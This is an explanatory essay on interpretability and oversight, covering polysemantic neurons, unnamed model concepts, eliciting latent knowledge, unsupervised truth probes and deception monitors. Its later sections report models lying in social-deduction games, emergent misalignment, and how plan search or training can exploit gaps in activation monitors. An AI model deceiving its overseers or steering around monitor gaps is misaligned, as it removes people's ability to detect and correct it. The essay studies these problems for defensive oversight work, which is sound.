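A category that seems useless or mixed may also be one that people have no word for. A neuron that fires for gates would seem normal to an English speaker, but someone whose language has unrelated words for a gate for people and a gate for vehicles might call it polysemantic. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a neuron that detects entropy, which would seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things to anyone who had never learned the concept.

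In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the mixtures found in neurons are rarely arbitrary. He describes a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds offshoots as training continues. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". No word covers all three, but the connection is easy to see once we know the order they appeared in. Similarly, a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines.

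A neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B can take positive or negative values, and each sign is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of the model, Cammarata estimates that roughly nine in ten poles do a single main job, though many also respond weakly to a few connected things. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the exact share with one main job depends on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as "one thing". In 2023, the OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but the standard for calling a neuron interpretable has also changed.

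An obvious objection is that people can invent a connection between almost any two things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, mentions a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. It might represent places with violent weather, or words that end in "-ado". Both explanations sound reasonable after the fact, but they can be tested against each other. If the first is right, the neuron should also fire on Kansas, and if the second is right, it should fire on "avocado".

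A good way to tell an unnamed concept from an invented one is to check whether the neuron fires on other examples of the proposed concept. People have suggested that the well-known neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars detects sleekness. *what are polysemantic neurons* points out that a sleekness neuron should also fire on snakes and ferrets, and this one did not. A neuron in GPT-2 XL fires on erotic stories and cooking instructions, which may have sensual pleasure in common. To test that label, we would check whether the neuron also fires on descriptions of massages and warm baths.

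An explanation of how a neuron developed can also be tested. Cammarata's explanation of that neuron would be wrong if "do it yourself" had appeared before "iy" during training. Tigges and colleagues also compare neurons with random directions in activation space. This is a useful control because an explainer that finds a coherent explanation for a random direction would probably find one for anything.

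A neuron's output can also show what its seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also to the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", but an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. In the paper's sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This suggests that some apparent polysemanticity comes from describing neurons only by their inputs. Since "John" is an ordinary word, this neuron could be labeled better without a new concept.

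Even if nearly every neuron is coherent, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

### Protein features with and without annotations

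Human language has less influence on a model trained on proteins, so the model's features might match fewer human concepts. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) tested this on ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and compared the features with expert annotations, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from the protein database Swiss-Prot.

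Up to 2,548 of the roughly 10,000 features in a single layer matched an annotated concept. Together they covered up to 143 concepts, or about 18 features per concept, which suggests a lot of feature splitting. Individual neurons had far fewer matches, at most 46 in a layer, covering 15 concepts. The model's features therefore represent biologists' categories well, even though it wasn't trained on biology textbooks.

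Most features still had no match, for several reasons. Some exposed gaps in Swiss-Prot's annotations. For example, one feature fires on a short motif called the Nudix box. It also fired on a protein whose entry didn't list the motif, though other evidence suggested that the protein has it. Other features responded to coherent patterns that Swiss-Prot doesn't label, and a language model could describe some of these from examples. A feature that nobody has managed to describe could represent unknown biology or be an artifact of the autoencoder.

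### Concept frustration

We can sometimes detect a missing concept because it disturbs the relations between concepts we already have. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a flatworlder who navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But the Earth is round, so someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both.

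Suppose a planet has a radius of 1, and we measure distances along a sphere at the traveller's depth. A traveller on the equator is 1.57 from each pole. After digging halfway to the centre, the traveller is 0.79 from each. On a flat world, digging down would change neither distance, so the flatworlder, who has no concept of depth, can't make sense of this.

The signs of the correlations show the conflict:

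| Pair of concepts | Correlation on a round world |
|---|---|
| Distance to North Pole, distance to South Pole | negative |
| Distance to North Pole, depth | negative |
| Distance to South Pole, depth | negative |

Both distances shrink as depth increases, so a change in depth alone would move them in the same direction, but the flatworlder expects them to move in opposite directions. To test for this in a model, we take two known concepts and one discovered feature, and multiply the signs of the feature's similarities to the two concepts. If the product differs from the sign of the similarity between the concepts, the three are frustrated. The term comes from physics, where three magnets can be arranged so that each tends to point the opposite way to the other two, though all three can't do so at once.

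The strength of the conflict, or frustration, is the size of the product of the feature's similarities to the two concepts. If a feature has similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 to two concepts that are negatively related, the frustration is 0.30. The score for a pair of concepts uses the feature with the strongest conflict, and a model's overall score is the average over all pairs.

Parisini and colleagues don't use ordinary cosine similarity, because two directions can look unrelated in activation space and still affect the model's answer in the same way. They train a small network to predict the answer from the activations, and calculate how fast its output changes along each direction. Two directions q and d count as similar if they tend to change the answer in the same way:

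similarity of q and d ∝ average of p(1 − p)(g · q)(g · d)

Here p is the predicted probability of the answer "yes", and g is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each entry of the activation. The average covers only inputs on which the network's prediction is uncertain. Frustration can appear only if g varies between inputs, because if g were always the same, every similarity would be 1 or −1 and the signs would always agree.

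The first experiment simulated the flatworlder's problem 50 times on a round world and 50 times on a flat one. The model had to predict whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. The frustration score was higher on the round world (p = 0.005), but a version of the score based on cosine similarity did not clearly separate the two worlds (p = 0.12).

Frustration also makes predictions worse for a concept bottleneck model, which has to base its answer on the known concepts alone. In a simplified setting, the best possible accuracy is

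accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √(signal / noise)

The signal measures how much of the answer can be predicted from the known concepts, both directly and through their correlation with the missing concept. Suppose one known and one missing concept have equal weight in the answer, the known concept has a variance of 1, and the noise is 1. If the two concepts are independent, the signal is 1 and the accuracy is 75%. If their covariance is 0.5, the signal is (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25 and the accuracy rises to 81%. If it is −0.5, the direct and indirect effects partly cancel, so the signal is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and the accuracy falls to 65%.

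In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate and worsened their estimates of the known concepts. A network that could use all the information in the activations did about equally well whether the missing concepts reinforced the known ones or opposed them. The bottleneck models therefore did worse because their list of concepts was inadequate, not because the task was harder.

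Finally, the team tested two tasks on real data. The first used positive and negative sentiment to detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines. The missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both even though the two are opposed. The second used white upperparts and a gull-like shape to tell gulls from terns, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two concepts.

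These two results are weak. Each has a p-value of 0.049 from ten rounds of cross-validation, and the rounds aren't independent because they share most of their training data. The researchers also chose missing concepts that they already knew would cause frustration, so the experiments show that the score can respond to a known gap, but they don't test whether it can reveal an unknown one. The score is based on the most conflicting feature, so it could rise just because an autoencoder has more features to choose from. Even a reliable score would only identify a feature that conflicts with our concepts, and people would still have to work out what that feature represents.

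### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for categories that have no human name. Their premise is that people and models divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. If a neuron responds to something like sentiment, calling it "sentiment" can lead us to assume that it matches our own concept. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", reminds us that the differences still need investigating.

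A useful new word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be used, and a word like "thing" is too vague. "Doomscroll" has stayed in use because it is specific and people often need it. The new concept must also be close enough to what people already know that they can learn it, which is why Schut and colleagues chose world champions as their students.

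One of the four opposing views the paper answers is that the gap will close by itself, because larger models keep getting better at human tasks such as writing poetry and code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that seemingly meaningless changes to a prompt still change models' answers, and that superhuman models will probably widen the gap. This is plausible for AlphaZero, but superhuman performance can also come from faster calculation with familiar concepts. A wider gap would not refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, since people might recognise the new concepts once they saw them, as the grandmasters perhaps did.

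A second view is that we already have all the words we need, because a long description can express any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but answer that long descriptions make communication impractical. Without the word "house", we would have to repeat its description every time, and we could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but it shows that existing words would be inconvenient rather than insufficient, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

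Others think that a complete map of a model's features and circuits would make new words unnecessary. The paper objects that such maps become unmanageable as models grow, and that a complete map of a worm's nervous system has not been enough to understand the worm. Supporters of the most exact approach want to avoid abstraction and reverse-engineer the network. The paper replies that someone must still choose a level of detail, since nobody would explain a model atom by atom. Both replies show that people need some kind of summary, but a summary could use either existing words or new ones.

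### Teaching new words to a model

Hewitt and colleagues also tried the idea by adding new words to a model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words. Two of the words stood for human concepts, response length and diversity, and using them in prompts changed the length and variety of the model's responses. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response, so that people could study what the model rates highly.

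In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught models new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, using examples of each. They then asked the models what the words meant. The explanation of the word trained on incorrect answers described a lack of complete or meaningful answers.

An explanation like this could be wrong, as any label could, so the team tested it by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word. An accurate explanation should change the model's behaviour in much the same way as the word does. This is similar to testing a feature's label by its effect on the output, and it doesn't require a person to judge whether the explanation sounds right.

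Some explanations passed this test even though they made little sense to people. They used what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to the concept but affect the model similarly. An explanation that works for the model may therefore mislead a person who reads it. Flattery, incorrect answers and response length also had human names before the training began. To find out whether a new word can convey a category that people lack, researchers would have to train the word on examples from a category such as AlphaZero's, then test whether people who read the model's explanation can recognise new cases.

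## What mismatched categories mean for oversight

A few of the distinctions an AI model represents matter far more for oversight than the rest, such as whether it is lying or whether it expects its plan to hurt someone, so people don't need to name them all. Finding these few in the model's activations and naming them correctly may reveal things that its behaviour hides, but people who get the names wrong may trust a system that they should have stopped.

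### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose forecast people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have made it without representing the swap somewhere in its activations.

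An obvious remedy is to ask. The developers add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
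- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

| Is the diamond in the room? | Diamond untouched | Clumsy theft on camera | Theft hidden by a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that people give in training | yes | no | not in the training data |
| Direct translator | yes | no | no |
| Human simulator | yes | no | yes |

The reporters differ only in the last column. Adding cases like these to the training data wouldn't help, because people would label them "yes". Any mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. As in Goodman's problem, two rules fit every case anyone has checked but give different answers for the next one.

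Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better data. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result truthfully. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an ideal viewer who checks for every known trick. The second reporter would still miss a theft based on physics that nobody has learned yet.

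### When the model has no category for "diamond"

The direct translator's task is easy if the predictor represents the diamond much as we do. A person might think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what occupies each point in space. The reporter can connect these two ontologies with a short rule, which is to check every point until it finds the diamond.

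Christiano and colleagues also describe larger mismatches. A predictor might describe the world in terms of atoms while people think about solid objects. Or it might forecast a society from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy cases, in which the model's categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not look like abstractions at all.

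A mismatch can undo methods that might otherwise favour the direct translator. One such method penalises complicated reporters. A translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of categories, whereas a simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 lines of code, a length that depends on people and not on the predictor. The dictionary might take 200 lines if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, 600 if it uses molecules, and 1,500 if it uses quantum fields. The penalty would favour the honest translator in the first two cases and the simulator in the third.

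Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents doesn't remove this difficulty. If "diamond" is a natural latent, some function recovers it from the predictor's variables, but the theorem sets no limit on how long that function is.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the vault example, invited others to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of the proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each.

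One family of proposals relies on continuity. Suppose a thief tries repeatedly to put a screen in front of the camera, each time twice as fast, and on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. A direct translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts almost alike, while a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". We could penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's activations barely change. But the predictor might store information as something like sentences. Inserting "not" would then change the activations only slightly but describe a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

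These counterexamples are possibilities, not forecasts. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. Real networks may be easier to translate.

### An impossibility theorem and how to escape it

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into a theorem. They distinguish truth from honesty. An answer is true if it gives the actual value of the thing in question, and honest if it gives the value that the AI system considers most probable. Their main assumptions are:

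1. The developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them.
2. The system is not mistaken about what it directly observes.
3. Training rewards the answers that an evaluator believes to be correct.
4. The training method is indifferent between all systems that earn the highest possible reward in every training situation, so any of them might result.

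If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, the theorem implies that training may produce an evaluation simulator, a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict, instead of an honest system. A companion result covers evaluators who do make mistakes during training. If the system can learn the pattern of these mistakes, every system that earns the highest reward is an evaluation simulator, because an honest system would earn less.

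Suppose an engineer correctly labels 1,000 pieces of code as working or broken. A system that reports whether the code works and a system that reports whether the engineer would approve it would both match all 1,000 labels. They would first give different answers on a piece of code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see.

Given these assumptions, the result is not very surprising, and it rules out only certainty. Actual training methods favour some solutions over others, and they might favour honest ones, though nobody can currently show that they do. The theorem is useful because it identifies indifference as the assumption that has to go. A training method must prefer one of two systems that behave identically in training, so it has to use something other than behaviour to choose between them. The complexity penalty is one attempt to do this. Friedl and colleagues also suggest using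 interpretability to provide feedback, but someone would then have to find the system's belief about the code among its activations, which brings back every problem with labels described earlier.

The first assumption also leaves out ontology mismatch, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerns something that has no counterpart in the system's model of the world. The theorem therefore applies to the easier version of the vault problem.

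### Goals written in an old ontology

An AI system can also replace its own categories as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense.

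His proposal is to translate each new state s into a probability distribution over the old states o, and to average the old utilities:

new utility(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × old utility(o)

The translation φ should let us use either model in place of the other. To test it, we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's prediction. We then search for the φ that minimizes the differences in both directions and for every action.

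de Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It discovers that there are five. The best translation sent both ends to the old ends, the second position to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end keeps a utility of 1 and everything else gets 0, as we would hope.

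Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four positions. The same translation gives the five positions utilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is right if the programmer meant "one step from the right-hand end" and wrong if the programmer meant "two steps from the left-hand end". Both descriptions referred to the same position in the old corridor, so nobody had needed to choose between them. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

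People who monitor activations face a smaller version of this crisis whenever a developer updates a model. An alarm attached to a feature or a probe is defined in terms of one model's categories, and the next version's activations differ. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) suggests that moving a monitor between models requires aligning only the structure that probes can detect, which is more manageable than aligning the entire activation. But if the new model has split the old category in two, someone still has to decide which part the alarm was meant to cover.

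### Searching for truth without labels

If a model had an identifiable category for true statements, we could read its verdict on the diamond directly. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for finding such a category without telling the algorithm which statements are true. Contrast-consistent search works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
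2. Record the activations for both versions, and subtract the average of each group so that the added word itself no longer stands out.
3. Train a probe to assign each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by making this loss small:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rewards confidence, because without it the probe could output 0.5 for everything.

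Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, not only the truth of its answer. For example, the property could be whether the question contains the word "banana". If the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that contain the word, and the reverse for all others, both terms of the loss are zero for every question, so no probe can do better.

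The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the team also tested whether training finds them. They asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Simple clustering methods sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some of them perfectly.

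A more realistic version added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. The methods then recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is close to the human simulator, because the methods found a category for what somebody believes. The activations still contained information about the review, but it was less prominent.

Later methods do better on standard tests. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It scored 77% on a set of maths problems, compared with 67% for contrast-consistent search, and 91% on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 63%.

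But standard tests may lack the distractions that cause problems. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added such distractions and tested a range of methods, including a variant of the one above that needs less compute. They used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the researchers prompted for accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On maths problems, more noticeable distractions did more harm. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character agreed with one of the solutions, less than 5 with extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense.

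Labelled examples help, but not reliably. Another of their tests required recognising malicious computer commands after seeing almost only safe ones. No method trained on these commands had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained on statements, labelled true or false, about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B version. The same kind of probe did no better than the other methods on political statements.

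A probe trained on statements labelled true or false can also learn something that only correlates with truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that one example is polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out that someone who writes pairs of true and false statements must already know which is which. We can write such pairs about simple facts, such as cats being mammals, but not about the questions where we most need the model's help.

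Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures would go unnoticed in practice. People want such methods for cases where they don't know the correct answers, so they cannot tell when a method has found political leaning instead of truth.

### Do "deception" features fire when models lie?

A sparse autoencoder provides a long list of labeled features, so an overseer could try to catch deception by looking up "deception" and watching that feature. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game in which the model secretly leads one of two teams. The other players ask which team it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models that played lied at least once.

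The team then examined features of the language model Gemma 2 during such lies. Features with the automatic labels "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most cases. Only one of the features they expected, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning down features related to deception as far as possible did not stop the model from lying about its side. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the intervention method seems to have worked.

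These labels may be wrong. A feature that responds to stories and news reports about deception could easily get the label "deception" from its top examples, yet have nothing to do with the model's own lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues consider this possibility, and also the possibility that lying involves many features at once. Their evidence is preliminary, since some models played only a few times.

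Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, give numbers for a similar question. In their game, impostors try to eliminate the other players, called crewmates, without being discovered. The researchers chose features of Llama 3.3 70B that best separated honest from dishonest answers to factual questions, then measured how well each feature distinguished impostors from crewmates. Here are five of the ten:

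| Label of the feature | AUC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The second and last labels mean nearly the same thing, but an overseer who relied on the last one would mostly have suspected the wrong players. Four of the ten features scored exactly 0.5, the score a feature would get if it never fired in the game. Two features worked very well, so the autoencoder had found something useful, but the labels didn't indicate which features these were.

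Probes trained on other data had AUCs of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception in the same game. The comparison is not direct, because the researchers trained the probes on a different model, Phi-4. Impostors also know their role from the prompt, so both kinds of detector may respond partly to the role rather than to deceiving.

Labels for reasoning have similar faults. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, collected features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. When they inserted a few of the words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning, 45–90% of the features activated, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Many of the features were evidently detecting words that often accompany reasoning, possibly including "therefore". An overseer who used them to check whether a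 model had thought a decision through could be falsely reassured when the model had only used such words.

### Features and probes as monitors

If people can name a concept and give examples of it, they can train a probe for it directly on the model's activations, without an autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions where classifiers based on autoencoder features would have an advantage, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and unreliable labels. These classifiers occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve on the ordinary ones alone.

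Deception seems to follow the same pattern. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes on the activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes on its features at one layer. The feature probes generally did as well or slightly worse. They improved some individual scores when the model was under pressure to help with something harmful, perhaps because the features helped separate deception from signals related to safety.

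Peng and colleagues explain that a classifier reading a feature list has less information than one reading the activation itself, because the features reconstruct the activation imperfectly. They recommend using features to discover which concepts matter, a task in which errors do less harm. Suppose a feature labelled "surprise" seems to predict which headlines people click on. Researchers can then mark every headline for surprise and test the prediction using those marks, without further need for the feature. The final result would not suffer if the feature had missed a third of the surprising headlines, whereas a monitor with the same gap would keep missing a third of the cases.

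This is a good argument, with two qualifications. First, Peng and colleagues note that a concept discovered this way may be familiar once someone points it out. Their successes therefore mostly show which named concept is relevant, much like the clusters Clio finds in conversations, and are weaker evidence about categories with no name. Second, Kantamneni and colleagues tested features on spotting misleading correlations and finding faulty datasets, two tasks that resemble discovery. Features did well at both, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

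Developers seem to divide the work roughly this way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would deprioritize sparse autoencoders, after comparisons like these. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* describes what companies use in deployed systems. OpenAI reports using moderation models, safety classifiers and monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Anthropic trains classifiers from written rules about what is allowed, and its newer safeguards combine them with linear probes. All of these methods start from categories that people have already defined. Discovered categories appear more often in audits, where Anthropic has used features, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens.

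### Features that pointed to a problem

OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature is probably the best-known case in which a discovered category helped with oversight. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, could make it malicious on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team looked for the cause in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after the bad training, and picked out the features whose activity had risen most. The toxic persona feature was one of these, and it fired most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. The original model gave malicious answers when the team increased the feature's activity, and the badly trained models behaved better when they reduced it.

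The team first found features that had changed, then tested which of them affected behaviour, and used the label mainly to understand the result. Even if "toxic persona" is slightly wrong, and "the speech of villains" or "contempt for the listener" would fit better, the feature still distinguishes the malicious models from the others, and changing it still changes what they do. An overseer who had instead started by searching a list of labels for "misalignment" might never have looked at this feature.

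Anthropic followed a similar order in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports the model's safety tests. It looked for features whose activity on prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour increased during training. Several seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. Suppressing such features made the model misbehave more often in some tests, much as removing the Jacobian lens's directions for "fake" and "fictional" did. The label matters more here, and Šekrst and Geld's objection applies again because the features might stand for "this looks artificial" rather than "this is a test".

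### A wrong label, a label with gaps, and no label

The failures in this section call for different precautions. Suppose a model lies in 100 of a million conversations, and two companies each monitor it with a feature labelled "deception":

| | Lies flagged | Honest conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong, and the feature responds to the topic of deception | 2 | 20,000 |
| The label is right, but the feature has gaps | 70 | 300 |

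The first company's feature fires on 2% of lies and 2% of everything else, so when it doesn't fire, the chance that the model is lying is still 1 in 10,000. The danger is that the company will take the lack of firing as evidence of honesty. When the second company's feature doesn't fire, the chance falls to about 3 in 100,000, which is some evidence of honesty.

A wrong label is fairly easy to expose if people have known lies and honest text about lying to test it on. The tests from earlier sections also help, such as inserting a few words or changing the feature and observing the output. But genuine lies are hard to get, because a model told to pretend may not represent its statements the same way as one that lies for its own advantage.

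A correctly labeled deception feature can pass those tests despite having gaps, because it responds to most lies and to little else. But the gaps are rarely random. Feature absorption, for example, could stop the feature from responding to one common kind of lie, such as hiding a fee. The company might then catch 70% of all lies but none about fees.

Gaps are more dangerous still when a system searches for plans that pass the monitor, as the vault's system does. Suppose only 1% of harmful plans fall into a gap, and the search considers 200 harmful plans that people would otherwise like. If each plan has an independent chance of slipping through, the probability that at least one does is

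1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A monitor that catches 99% of harmful plans on average would then fail to protect the diamond most of the time. Training a model to avoid setting off the monitor could have a similar effect. It helps to use several monitors with different gaps and to keep some of them out of both the search and the training. Once people have found a gap, they can fill it by training a probe on the missed cases.

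When a category has no label, overseers who rely on labels get no warning about it. Searching through features is most useful when people have a word for the category but haven't attached it yet. If no word exists, an overseer can still watch whether an unnamed feature accompanies bad outcomes, as OpenAI's team could have done with the toxic persona feature before naming it. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried something similar with 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information. Without using labels, they found that the overall pattern of feature activity differed between prompts that led to illegal trades and those that led to refusals. Some of the features that differed most concerned trading code and quantities, so the pattern may partly reflect the text of a trade rather than a decision to break the law.

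This approach works for an unnamed category because the category's effects usually have names, such as theft, injury or fraud. But it also needs examples in which people have recognised those effects. In the vault, the thefts that matter most are the ones nobody has noticed, so the overseer would have labelled them as successes.
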